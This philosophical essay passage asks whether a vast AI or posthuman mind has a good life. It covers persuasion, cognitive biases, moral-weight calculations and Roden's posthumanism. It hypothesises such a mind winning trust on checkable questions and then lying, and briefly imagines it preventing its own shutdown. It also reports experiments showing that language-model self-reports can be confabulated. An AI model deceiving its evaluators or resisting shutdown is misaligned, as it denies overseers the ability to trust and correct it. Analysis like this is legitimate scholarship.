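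Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, suggests a closer link than a series of messengers. Posthumans might not think in anything like sentences, but the technology that created them might also create "bi-formatted" beings, who could think both in sentences and in the posthuman way. He sees no grounds for declaring posthumans impossible to understand in principle. Vinge's analogy with the rise of humankind suggests that we might understand such a mind no better than a rat understands justice or public transport. Roden replies that a permanent limit of this kind would require a fixed human nature, and that people already extend their thinking with tools. Someone doing a long calculation on paper, for example, can keep track of far more numbers than she could in her head.

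Paper helps a person calculate because she can use the result without holding the whole sum in mind. It is less clear that an interface could do this for a feeling. A Japanese-English interpreter can enjoy a Japanese pun but fail to convey it to an English audience. Similarly, a bi-formatted being might know exactly what the vast mind's activity was like but be able to tell us only that it was worth having.

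The part of the being that talked to us might also be wrong about the rest. In an experiment by Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux, a split-brain patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken claw while his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel. When they asked him why, he said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, hadn't seen the snow, so he made up a reason, apparently without knowing it.

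Experiments on language models in 2025 found a similar mixture of accurate and invented reports. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found one process estimating the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one. Later that year, Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's processing and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best conditions, and it almost never claimed to notice one when he had inserted nothing. Neither experiment shows whether the models feel anything, but together they show that some of a system's reports about itself can depend on its actual states while others are plausible guesses, and that a listener can't tell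 which are which from the wording.

### Becoming such a mind in stages

If messages can't convey what a vast mind's experience is like, a person could try to become one. The letter's writer promises that the change can be as gradual as growing up. But Nagel notes that even if he could gradually turn into a bat, nothing in his current make-up would let him imagine what the later stages would be like. The person would know what the experience is like once she had changed, but the rest of us would still have to ask her about it.

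She might also judge differently by then. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, argues that radical enhancement would change the standards by which people later evaluated it. He thinks we have little choice but to decide by our current values. Those values include some openness to change, which is enough for many everyday choices but not fully adequate for one so dramatic. He therefore favours small steps. One advantage is that a person who had taken only one step could still talk easily with those who had taken none.

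Suppose engineers enlarged a woman's mind for a year and then returned her brain to its old size, with as many memories as it could hold. Unlike someone reading a letter from an enlarged mind, she would have had the experience herself. But a human brain can't hold all of it, so she might remember only a few fragments and that it was wonderful, and strongly wish to go back. Her friends would still have to rely on her account of something they hadn't experienced. Several people who returned with similar memories, and who hadn't compared notes, would be more convincing.

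A way of life that is good for those born into it may be less good for a newcomer. Richard Gregory and Jean Wallace studied Sidney Bradford, an Englishman who lost his sight as a baby and regained it at 52 through corneal grafts. He could read capital letters by sight almost at once because he had learned them by touch at school. But he found the world drab, flaking paint upset him, and he became depressed. The people who had told him that sight was good were sincere, but they had grown up with it, while he had spent half a century building a life without it. Planet-sized minds could likewise be right to report that their life is marvellous for minds built for it, even if it would not be for a person who joined them late.

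Roden thinks that the important features of posthumans may be impossible to predict before posthumans exist. He infers that anyone who wants to evaluate them has an interest in creating or becoming them, though he acknowledges that some would be very bad for humans. If we built a vast mind to find out what it is like, we might not be able to stop the experiment once it had begun.

### Trusting a speaker who can out-argue you

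Even if the mind in B can tell us that its life is good, we need a reason to believe it. We can state how much a message should change our view as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(message if good) / P(message if not good)

Suppose we start with even odds that a life is good. An ordinary witness might call it good 90% of the time if it is and 10% of the time if it isn't, so her testimony would raise the odds to 9 to 1. A vast mind might be able to write an equally persuasive letter in either case. If it would also be willing to, we would be just as likely to receive the letter whether the life was good or not, so the odds should stay even however persuasive we find it.

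Persuasive skill is harmless in a speaker who would never use it to mislead us. A child can safely believe a brilliant mother who says the medicine will help, even though the mother could convince her of almost anything, because the child has other evidence that her mother loves her. We would need comparable evidence, independent of what the mind in B tells us, that it wouldn't mislead us.

The writer of the letter has an interest in the outcome, because the letter ends by asking the reader to help bring the writer into existence. Possible minds that would rather not exist would presumably write a different letter or none, so a reader who receives only invitations has a biased sample. Even a sincere writer could be mistaken if its designers had made it approve of its own existence.

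We could test a vast mind on claims we can check even if we couldn't have worked them out ourselves. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but finding them from their product can be very hard, so a person could confirm the mind's answer without knowing how it found it. A more relevant test would be for the mind to predict which of a thousand unfamiliar pieces of music a particular listener would love. Success would show that it understood something about human pleasure, but not that it was honest about its own, since it could answer checkable questions accurately to gain our trust before lying about its experience.

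Reports from minds with opposed interests are harder to fake. Suppose two vast minds were competing for the same star, and each had a lot to gain by showing that the other's life was wretched. If each still admitted that the other's life was good, that would be some evidence that it was. Future B has only one mind, so we couldn't use this check there. We might instead look at what that mind did before it knew anyone was watching, such as whether it kept returning to its activity when it could easily have stopped.

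A listener can also protect herself by limiting the reply. She might ask whether the life is good and allow only "yes" or "no", which leaves almost no room for a clever argument, though the mind could still lie. The answer would not tell her what the experience is like, but a longer message might not have done so either.

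## Correcting for the failures of imagination

If we can't trust a letter from the mind in Future B, we have to imagine its life ourselves. We will make mistakes, but some are regular enough to correct, just as we can still use a thermometer that always reads two degrees high if we know about the error. Mistakes of imagination are harder to correct because they go in opposite directions, so we have to work out which one we are making.

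Suppose an admirer describes Future B like this: "A mind the size of a planet has spent a billion years in unbroken bliss. It does one thing, which is beyond human understanding, and it has no rival, no friend and no regrets." Some people will find this magnificent and others bleak. Both reactions may come more from the wording than from anything that would make such a life good or bad.

### Too familiar or too vague

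*Actually possible* (Carlsmith 2021) distinguishes concrete visions of an extremely good future from sublime ones. Concrete visions describe life in specific, human terms, such as a friend's hope to sit on a giant pile of pizza and play video games all day. Literary utopias tend to change the politics or the sexual customs and leave the people much as they are. Carlsmith thinks concrete visions can help people care about a better world, but he worries that they are far too small.

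The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, ends with his example of this mistake. Some great apes are deciding whether to evolve into humans, and they list having a lot of bananas as one of the advantages. They are right about that, but they miss nearly everything else about being human. We make the same mistake because we can only imagine using things we already know, and the easiest way to imagine a better life is to add more of what we like and take away what hurts.

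Carlsmith uses the example to argue that the future could be much better than we expect, but it shows only that the apes' list was incomplete. A full list would also have included disadvantages that no ape could foresee, such as what humans would do to other apes, every species of which is now endangered. Someone who notices that she is judging the future only by goods she already knows should therefore widen her estimate in both directions.

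One sign of this error is a picture of the future that contains only things we already want. To check for it, we can cross out everything a chimpanzee could want, such as food, safety and freedom from pain. If nothing is left, the picture probably omits most of what would matter in that future.

Sublime visions leave out familiar human details, which might be wrong, and stress that the future is beyond us. Carlsmith compares them to describing heaven as eternal union with God, which no finite mind can comprehend. This is less parochial than angels singing hymns, but it is also less exciting, because the missing details are what made us care. Similarly, hell described as "separation from God" is much less frightening than hell described as torture.

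A vision has gone too far in this direction if it would fit a terrible future equally well. "Beyond human understanding" also fits a mind in incomprehensible torment, so it can't be a reason to think that a mind is happy. We can check for this problem by asking what a description rules out. Practical questions also help, because, as Carlsmith points out, a utopia would be a physical place with its own frictions, limits and ways of settling conflicts. We can ask how the mind in B gets rid of its heat, and whether it has to interrupt its favourite activity when a cooling pipe breaks. The answers won't tell us what its bliss is like, but they stop us from mistaking a vague, pleasant image for a description of its life. Carlsmith's own remedy, extrapolating from our best moments, also gives the vision some content.

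### Orwell's complaint about happiness

George Orwell, writing in *Tribune* under the name John Freeman (1943), complained that every attempt to describe permanent happiness had failed. Dickens's Cratchits, the poor family in *A Christmas Carol*, are convincingly happy because for once they have enough to eat. H. G. Wells abolished war, dirt and disease in his utopias, but Orwell doubted that anyone wanted to live there. The noble horses Swift admired in *Gulliver's Travels* are dreary, though he was superb at attacking human beings. Preachers could terrify a congregation with the details of hell, but for heaven they fell back on words like "ecstasy" and "bliss".

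Orwell suspected that people can imagine happiness only by contrast. Societies of overworked people pictured heaven as endless rest. He compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache. So another sign to look for is that each pleasure in an imagined world remedies a complaint of the person who imagined it.

The essay is good evidence about writers and readers, but much weaker evidence about how good a life could be. Carlsmith similarly argues that a perfect society might be possible even if nobody today can describe one. Stories also need trouble, so a novelist can do little with a year in which nothing goes wrong for a family, even though such a year is good for the family.

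Human pleasures fade with repetition, but a designed mind need not have that limit, so it might be happy all the time. Even if happiness requires contrast, the contrast doesn't have to involve suffering, since someone who has only ever eaten well can still tell a good dinner from a wonderful one.

Orwell's remark about hell suggests a bias in how we judge Future B. If we can picture misery in detail but bliss only vaguely, a version of B in agony will seem more real to us than a version in bliss. That is no reason to think the agony is more likely or more intense. We can check for this bias by describing both versions at the same length and level of detail. If we can't describe the bliss that fully, we should ignore how vivid the agony seems and compare the reasons for expecting each version.

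### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Numbers cause a different problem. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected officials to use surveys to put a price on the damage, and it paid economists to test such surveys. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked three separate groups what they would pay for a plan to stop migratory birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. The groups received the same questionnaire, except that the plan would save 2,000 birds in one version, 20,000 in another and 200,000 in the third.

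| Birds saved | Average payment offered | Payment per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

Desvousges had expected the survey to pass this test easily and later wrote that the result surprised him. A companion experiment, which compared preventing small oil spills with preventing all spills, produced similar results. To explain the bird result, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil, almost regardless of how many birds are at stake, and offer a sum that reflects how the picture makes them feel.

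Critics have found several weaknesses in the study. Exxon stood to gain if surveys like this looked unreliable, although Kevin Boyle, one of the study's economists, says the company put no pressure on the team. The questionnaires also described the three numbers as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population. People who cared more about the species surviving than about individual birds had little reason to pay more for the larger numbers. Boyle adds that each person saw only one number, whereas shoppers usually compare options. Later studies that let people compare options found them more sensitive to quantity. In a 1997 review, the economist Richard Carson found that people paid more for larger quantities in most tests of this kind.

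But people who pay more for a larger number may still not pay in proportion to it, and they usually see Future A as the respondents saw the birds, as one large number with nothing to compare it to. We are insensitive to the number if adding or removing a zero wouldn't change how we feel. Setting the two numbers side by side helps, as does turning them into something familiar. Thinking about each of the 10^16 people in A for one second would take over 300 million years. This shows that we had no feel for the number, and it doesn't give us one, so we should do the comparison by arithmetic.

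Reflection seems to make people give more weight to a population's total welfare. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2024) ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants. People cared about both total and average welfare, and their preference for the higher total grew stronger when the researchers prompted them to reflect. Their views after reflection could still be wrong, but their first reactions were evidently not their settled views.

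### Whether to trust intuitions about huge numbers

Philosophers have argued about this mostly in connection with Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Most people find this very hard to believe.

In *Weighing Lives* (2004), John Broome replies that nobody has an intuitive grasp of even tens of billions of people, so we have no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about them. He compares ethics to building bridges. People could judge by eye whether a log would hold their weight, because they had long experience with wood. When they began to cross wide rivers with steel and concrete, their intuitions failed and they needed engineering.

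*In defence of repugnance* (Huemer 2008) accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and argues that several things may distort the intuition against it, such as the large numbers involved, or imagining a miserable life when we try to imagine one barely worth living. *Revisionary intuitionism* (Huemer 2008) proposes that we trust abstract, formal intuitions more than most intuitions about particular cases. An example is the principle that if world A is better than world B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. We can judge this principle without picturing anybody, so our inability to picture billions of people can't distort our judgment of it.

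Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, grants that we can't imagine very large numbers but defends our intuitions about them. He compares two years of excruciating torture for one person with mild one-minute hangnail pains, each felt by a different person. Many people think that no number of hangnails would be worse than the torture. Pummer starts with quantities they can imagine, such as 4 years' worth of hangnails (about 2.1 million), and keeps doubling up to 128 years' worth. If some enormous number of hangnails would seem worse than the torture, people should become a little less confident that the torture is worse as the number rises towards it. Many people's confidence doesn't drop at all. Pummer concludes that they have reason to believe they would still think the torture worse if they could imagine any number of hangnails.

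This is a clever way round Broome's objection, but we would also expect constant confidence from people who had stopped noticing the numbers. If the tipping point were at a trillion years' worth of hangnails, going from 4 to 128 years would cover only 5 of the roughly 38 doublings needed to reach it, and people might easily miss such a small loss of confidence. Pummer could reply that anyone who has been in a full football stadium has a feel for tens of thousands of people, so we can test the claim beyond 128 years.

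The bird study doesn't refute him either, because it varied the number of birds suffering the same harm. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* points out that such studies have limited relevance to comparing harms of very different intensity. A person could offer $80 to save any number of birds and still be right that no amount of mild discomfort outweighs extreme suffering. Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, considers these surveys alongside evidence such as the limits of the brain's basic number systems and people's tendency to feel more for one victim than for a group. He finds none of it a convincing reason to dismiss our intuitions.

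Philosophers also disagree about whether size is to blame. Johan Gustafsson thinks our intuitions fail because of extreme trade-offs, not large numbers as such. Jacobsson, in a student thesis, notes that this explanation helps with versions of the Repugnant Conclusion that involve fewer people, which are a problem for Broome. But he argues that Gustafsson has to explain why our supposedly unreliable judgments are so systematic.

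A reasonable compromise is to ask whether we would make the same judgment about numbers we can picture. If someone thinks it wrong to torture one person to spare a busload of people a hangnail each, her view doesn't depend on failing to grasp a trillion, although she may be wrong to extend it that far. If she thinks a world of 10^16 happy people is hardly better than a world of 10^10, smaller numbers don't support her view, because she would notice the difference between one happy person and a million, which is the same ratio.

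### Admiring minds and reading feelings into them

Carlsmith suggests that the gap between a sufficiently advanced mind and a human is more like the gap between a human and an ant than the gap between John von Neumann and Homer Simpson. This comparison is a good way to stop us imagining future minds as slightly cleverer people, but it can easily produce awe, which makes us think well of things for bad reasons.

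In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students one of two filmed interviews with the same lecturer, who had a foreign accent and was warm in one film and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance and accent more appealing, but denied that liking him had affected these ratings. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Size and intelligence may work like the lecturer's warmth, leading us to judge unrelated qualities more favourably.

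Bostrom points out that people often expect very intelligent minds to be mild and bookish, although both von Neumann and Bertrand Russell advocated a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union or the threat of one. The New Yorker's profile describes Eurisko, a computer program that taught itself a naval war game in 1981. It won a national tournament with thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable, and won again the next year by sinking its own damaged ships. No real lives were at stake in the game, but Eurisko's wins show that good strategy doesn't require any concern for sailors.

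Awe has probably affected our judgment if our praise would fit a miserable mind just as well. We can check by imagining a second mind of the same size and intelligence in constant agony. If "vast", "ancient" and "brilliant" still apply, they aren't reasons to think that the original mind has a good life.

We also read human feelings into things that may not have them. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. All but one described it mostly in terms of living beings, typically people chasing or bullying one another. If people see a triangle as a bully, they will easily see a planet-sized brain as a lonely genius. Part of the problem, according to The New Yorker, is that intelligence in people comes with emotion and social awareness, but an artificial intelligence need not have either.

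We may be projecting human feelings onto a mind when we describe it with an emotion word that no fact supports. To check, we can replace the word with whatever would have to be true for it to apply. A lonely mind, for example, must want company and lack it, so if we know only that a mind is alone, we should call it alone. The same check works against the opposite mistake, denying that a mind can suffer because it has no face. If a mind struggles to escape a state and would give up nearly anything to end it, we should suspect suffering just as strongly whether or not it can cry, subject to the usual doubts about whether it is conscious.

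### Recoil and the reversal test

Some people recoil from futures like B before finding anything wrong with them. The bioethicist Leon Kass, writing about human cloning in 1997, argued that repugnance can express wisdom we can't fully put into words. It sometimes does, since most of us would reject a proposal to farm people for food without waiting for an argument. But people have felt the same repugnance at interracial marriage, so the strength of the feeling doesn't tell us whether it expresses wisdom.

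Familiarity is part of the explanation. *Nick Bostrom*, an Effective Altruism Forum introduction to Bostrom's work, describes how people tell consoling stories about terrible conditions they can't change. When a remedy appears, these stories make it harder to accept, and people may defend the old condition as if it were good. Wording matters too. The New Yorker describes trillions of minds merging into a "cyber-soup". Bostrom is unsure whether any such state would be very good, but he observes that many religious traditions see merging with something greater as a form of heaven. If we find the first description disgusting and the second appealing, we are probably reacting to the words.

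Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) designed the reversal test to detect a preference for things as they are. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, such as human intelligence. We then ask whether it would be good to reduce it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she needs to explain why the present amount is the best, or at least why we can't improve on it. If she can't, we have reason to suspect she favours the present amount merely because it is the present one.

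Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test. In it, a chemical in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and everyone takes a gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so people will end up more intelligent than ever before. Few people would say they should then find a way to make themselves less intelligent again. Anyone who opposed the same increase at the start has to explain why it is acceptable when it happens this way.

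The test moves the burden of proof, and sometimes people can meet it. We don't want a living room to be much hotter or colder than 20 degrees, and we can easily explain why. Bostrom and Ord allow several good reasons to leave a quantity alone: evolution may have set it well, or changing it may be costly, risky or unfair to someone. The test works on one quantity at a time, while B differs from human life in many ways at once. It is also most useful for modest changes. Someone can agree that slightly larger minds would be better without agreeing that a mind 10^16 times larger would be, because the best size could lie anywhere in between.

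### Correcting the picture of Future B

In the admirer's description, "unbroken bliss" and "no regrets" are what a tired human might wish for. They may be true, but they are only the goods we find easy to imagine, so anyone who found the description magnificent or dull because of them should be less sure of that judgment. We should drop "beyond human understanding", since it could also describe a torment. We can replace it with something we have stipulated about B, that the mind values its activity above everything else. This is some reason to think its life is good, though a weaker one if its designers built in that approval.

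The descriptions "the size of a planet" and "no rival" would apply equally to a mind in agony. Size may still affect how much welfare the mind can have, but that effect should be calculated with an explicit value of k.

The billion years make the largest difference to the verdict. They favour B only if Future A is shorter. If A lasts as long, B's mind still needs 10^16 times a human's welfare to match A. Nothing in the admirer's description suggests that it has that much, so a person who preferred B because the picture impressed her no longer has a reason to prefer it.

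Other corrections favor B. "No friend" makes the mind sound lonely, but we have no evidence that it wants company. The objection then fails for a hedonist or a desire theorist, but it still holds for someone whose objective list of goods includes friendship.

The single activity may also repel people, and we can apply the reversal test to this reaction. If someone thinks B's mind has too little variety but that more variety than humans have would also be bad, we can ask why the human amount is ideal. Humans have good reason to vary what they do because they get bored, but B's mind is content. If someone instead thinks more variety would always be better, they pass the test and their objection to B stands, but they should also count the human-like lives in A as narrower than they could be.

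After these corrections, we can say that a conscious mind has lived alone for a billion years, without pain and mostly doing what it values most. That life still sounds probably good for the mind, but we have no grounds for calling it better than A.

We need to correct our picture of A too, because its people are like us and we tend to fill in details the description leaves out. We may imagine them at dinner with old friends, but an equally familiar world could contain 10^16 people who dread going to work. Our preference for A should rest on the stipulation that its lives have positive welfare, not on how easily we can imagine living them.

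## Combining the estimates and acting before the answer is known

We still don't know k, which sets how quickly a mind's welfare grows with its size, but an evaluator can state her credence in each value, meaning how probable she thinks it is. Suppose she gives 50% to k being 0, 30% to 0.5, 19% to 1 and 1% to 1.25. These figures are invented, but they suit someone who doubts that size matters much and has found no decisive argument against a k above 1. For simplicity, she also assumes that every life in both futures is good.

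### Two units and two answers

She starts by counting in human lives. Future A is worth 10^16 whatever k is. Future B's expected value has one term for each value of k:

EV(B) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 10^8 + 0.19 × 10^16 + 0.01 × 10^20 ≈ 10^18

B comes out about 100 times better than A. The hypothesis that k is 1.25 supplies 99.8% of B's total, although she is 99% sure it is false. A would match B only if she lowered her credence in that hypothesis to about 1 in 12,000.

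She could equally well count in units of the mind in B. B is then worth 1, and a human life is worth anything from 1 (if k is 0) down to 10^-20 (if k is 1.25). A has 10^16 of those lives, so

EV(A) = 0.5 × 10^16 + 0.3 × 10^8 + 0.19 × 1 + 0.01 × 10^-4 ≈ 5 × 10^15

Now A is about 5 × 10^15 times better than B, and nearly all of its total comes from the hypothesis that size makes no difference. Neither her credences nor the futures have changed. Other units give other answers:

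| Unit of welfare | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mind the size of a honeybee's | 3.7 × 10^20 | 1.8 × 10^24 | B about 4,800 times better |
| A human mind | 10^16 | 10^18 | B about 100 times better |
| A mind of 65 brain-equivalents | 5.4 × 10^15 | 5.4 × 10^15 | About equal |
| The mind in B | 5 × 10^15 | 1 | A about 5 × 10^15 times better |

This happens because the unit has the same value under every hypothesis, while everything else can be worth far more or far less. A hypothesis that makes something a million times more valuable outweighs one that makes it a million times less valuable, since the second can only lower its value towards zero, so the average favours whatever wasn't chosen as the unit.

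The effect appears in small cases too. In Reducing Suffering's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, Tomasik imagines thinking it equally likely that a chicken counts as 2/3 or 1/10 of a human. The average is 0.38. But if we count in chickens, a human is worth either 1.5 or 10, which averages 5.75, so a chicken is worth only 0.17 of a human.

The name comes from a puzzle about money. You hold one of two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much as the other. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain double your amount or half of it, so on average it should contain 1.25 times as much, and you should want to swap. But someone holding the other envelope could reason the same way, and you can't both gain. The mistake is to treat "your amount" as a fixed unit when it is the smaller sum in one case and the larger in the other. If the envelopes contain £10 and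 £20, you stand to gain or lose £10 by swapping. Counting in pounds therefore removes the puzzle, but welfare has no obvious equivalent unit.

### Ways to repair the calculation

In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, Michael St. Jules argues that we should hold the value of human welfare fixed, because we understand what welfare is worth from our own experience and value that experience directly. A woman with toothache knows how bad it is, whatever k is, but she doesn't know how it compares with the pains of other minds. St. Jules applies the rule to aliens and artificial systems as well as animals. The evaluator should therefore keep her first calculation and prefer B.

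A commenter on *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights* asked what a sentient alien would think of this, since it could object to our measuring welfare in human units. The mind in B could use its own welfare as the fixed unit for the same reason we use ours. If it shared the evaluator's credences, it would conclude that A was about 5 × 10^15 times better, while the evaluator would conclude that B was 100 times better. Each would recommend the other's future, like two people who both want to swap envelopes. No mind has yet lived both ways, but one that had could settle the matter by comparing the two experiences.

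Instead of averaging, Tomasik prefers to imagine a parliament where each view has a faction and the factions bargain over how to use his resources. In our example, the factions that favour A have 80% of the seats, the faction for a k of 1 is indifferent, and the faction that favours B has 1%. Suppose they let that last faction use 1% of the hardware for a single mind and give the rest to people like those in A. If k is 0 or 0.5, this loses about 1% of the value of A. If k is 1.25, the smaller mind still has a welfare of about 3 × 10^17, which makes the result over 30 times better than A alone. This hedge doesn't depend on the unit, because each comparison stays within one hypothesis. It helps less when the choice can't be divided.

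Another repair gives every hypothesis the same scale. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, describes several ways to do this. It notes that philosophers don't agree on which is right or whether such comparisons mean anything. For each hypothesis, the simplest method sets the best possible outcome to 1 and an outcome with no value to 0. If A and B are the only options, A's expected score is 0.99 and B's is 0.20.

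This ranking depends on what else is possible. Suppose the same hardware could also run the 10^22 tiny minds considered earlier, each with a millionth of a brain-equivalent. These would be by far the best option if k were 0 or 0.5, so A would score almost nothing under those hypotheses. A's expected score would fall to 0.19, putting it behind B, which would stay at 0.20. This reversal is odd, because the tiny minds change nothing about A or B. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), concerns methods that use statistical features of the whole range of outcomes, such as the variance (a measure of how widely values are spread). These methods use more information than the best outcome alone, but they still need a list of outcomes.

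*Multiplier arguments are often flawed*, a post about comparing charities, more modestly suggests writing out a table of how the options compare under each credible theory, rather than considering only the cases with a large upside. Our evaluator's table would show an 80% probability that A is ahead, 19% that they tie and 1% that B is ahead. She would still have to choose, but the table would make clear that B can have 100 times the expected value without probably being better.

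I think the human unit is the most reasonable for a person judging today, because she has to start from a kind of welfare she knows. But with this unit, the hypothesis she thinks least likely determines her decision.

### Small chances of enormous value

The problem gets worse if she considers larger values of k. If k were 1.5, the mind in B would have a welfare of 10^24, so even a credence of 1 in 10,000 would add 10^20 to B's expected value, a hundred times as much as all the other hypotheses together. To keep larger values from dominating the expected value, she would have to become at least 10,000 times less confident with each further step of 0.25, and nobody has good enough evidence about k to justify that.

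Forethought makes a similar argument about the best uses of resources. Someone might think that the best use is probably ten times as good as most others but could be a thousand times as good. She should then also consider that it could be 100,000 or ten billion times as good. It would be unreasonable for her confidence to fall a hundredfold at each step, so the expected value may be infinite, as it is in the St Petersburg game. You toss a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is £2 if this happens on the first toss, £4 on the second, £8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds £1 to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite, although hardly anyone would pay £1,000 to play.

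Philosophers call a way of deciding fanatical if even a tiny chance of a large enough prize can always outweigh a certain good. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people at any one time, with very little suffering. Views on which value rises in proportion to resources imply that we should give up this utopia for a gamble most people would refuse, with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise.

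One way to refuse is to put a ceiling on value. If no future could be worth more than 10^17 human lives, a k of 1.25 would add only 10^15 to B's expected value, and A would be more than three times better. A is better under any ceiling below about 8 × 10^17. But if the ceiling applies to the whole universe, how much good we can do today depends, oddly, on how happy the ancient Egyptians were or how many flourishing aliens there are. And if the universe already contains enormous numbers of beings, anything humans can add is small compared with the total. Over such a small range, value would rise nearly in proportion to what humans add, so the ceiling might make little practical difference.

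A hell ten times larger seems about ten times worse, though a wonderful world ten times larger may not seem ten times better. Forethought infers that there is probably no limit to how bad a world can be. Suppose goodness does have a limit and a pleasant solar system is already close to it, while a hell could fill the roughly 10^22 star systems within reach. Then a chance of that hell greater than about 1 in 10^22 would make humanity's survival bad on balance. Few people who want a limit on goodness would accept that conclusion.

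The evaluator could instead ignore very small probabilities, as people do when they cross a quiet road. But 1% isn't very small, and hardly anyone would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. Whether a cut-off excludes a hypothesis also depends on how finely she divides it. If she ignored anything below 0.5%, she would count the 1% hypothesis that k is about 1.25, but not if she split it into four narrower hypotheses of 0.25% each.

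None of these repairs is good enough to justify either building B because of the 1% or ruling it out forever. So much depends on k that learning more about it first would be very valuable.

### Roden's impasse

The most direct way to learn about vast minds would be to make one. Roden reaches a similar idea through a problem he calls the posthuman impasse. People are already developing technologies, from AI to genetic engineering, that might eventually produce beings who are no longer human. We could account for these beings by assessing the ethics of helping to create them, or discount them and consider only the effects on humans and their modestly enhanced relatives.

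Discounting posthuman futures seems irresponsible, because they would result from our actions, and while some might be wonderful, others could kill everyone or do something worse. We therefore seem obliged to account for them, but that may be impossible. Roden mentions Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents run an economy too fast for anyone with a personal stream of consciousness to follow, and inhabited planets are ground up for more "productive" uses. Stross can make this world dreadful because he invented it, but people who met real posthumans would have to find out for themselves whether the posthumans' world was dreadful. If posthumans were as unlike us as we are unlike other primates, we might be unable to judge their lives fairly.

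Roden argues against escaping the impasse by denying that posthumans will ever exist. He notes that evolution has produced new forms of life before, including humans, and sees no sign that this has stopped.

We could also list the essential features of human beings and judge each change by the feature it removes. Losing the ability to deliberate, for example, would produce beings who weren't moral persons, which looks like a clear loss. Roden rejects this method because he doubts that there is a human essence. He instead defines posthumans by their independence from humanity in a wide sense, which includes people and the languages, machines and institutions they maintain and rely on. Posthumans appear when technical change enables some part of this network to function and reproduce outside it, which he calls a disconnection.

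Under this definition, posthumans could be almost anything, and their morally important features would emerge only as the process ran. Afterwards, people could study the new beings and predict what similar processes would produce. For this reason, Roden thinks we have an interest in making or becoming posthumans.

This argument moves too quickly from wanting to know something to having a reason to bring it about. A woman thinking of driving across a frozen lake should find out whether the ice will hold, but driving onto it is a bad way to find out. If she takes the road around the shore, she no longer needs to know. Our duty to assess posthumans might also disappear if we decided not to create any.

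Roden could answer that present research may already be leading to a disconnection without our knowing it. When logicians such as Boole and Frege developed formal languages in the nineteenth century, nobody could have foreseen that computer programming would grow out of their work. Giving up technology would be no safer, because people now depend on it. These points are a good reason to study where our technologies are heading, but a much weaker reason to create posthumans on purpose.

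### Precaution and choices that can't be undone

The precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on people who want to do something that might cause great harm. That seems to rule out Roden's proposal, because he thinks nobody can show beforehand that a disconnection would go well. He replies that the strictest form of the principle defeats itself, because nearly every action has uncertain long-term effects and would be forbidden, including abandoning a technology. A more reasonable form would require some evidence of harm, but he thinks that evidence will appear only when a disconnection is close, so we have to get close enough to see it.

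Roden goes further in *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*. He argues that precaution makes sense only if we know the worst case, and that we can't know it for posthumans. He also thinks becoming posthuman is better than watching others do it, because those who take part may be able to shape posthuman life. He ends by endorsing radical self-alteration.

People take sensible precautions without knowing the worst case. A forager who finds an unfamiliar mushroom doesn't eat it, because she doesn't know what it would do to her. We also already know of some terrible possibilities, such as human extinction or a vast mind in permanent agony, and we can try to avoid them without being sure that nothing is worse.

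The reviewer of Roden's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agrees with him that precaution assumes some control over the process, and that people will probably identify the dangerous technologies too late. The reviewer compares this to discovering that you have crossed a bridge only once you are on the other side. This counts against strict precaution, but at least as much against going closer to look, because a warning that comes only when a disconnection is about to happen may be too late to stop it.

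Whether it is worth making a vast mind to learn about it therefore depends on whether we could undo the choice. Suppose its life would be worth either 100 or −100, with equal probability. If we can't undo the choice, the expected value of making it is zero. If we could run the mind for a short trial and end it if its life was bad, the expected value would be close to 50, less any suffering during the trial. But a mind might want to go on living even if its life seemed bad to us, and a mind the size of a planet might be able to stop us from switching it off.

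We would also learn less from one trial than Roden suggests. By his own account, very different technologies could lead to disconnections, and seeing one would let us predict only others of the same type. We might learn little about the mind in B from meeting a peaceful swarm of small machines.

### Small steps and long waits

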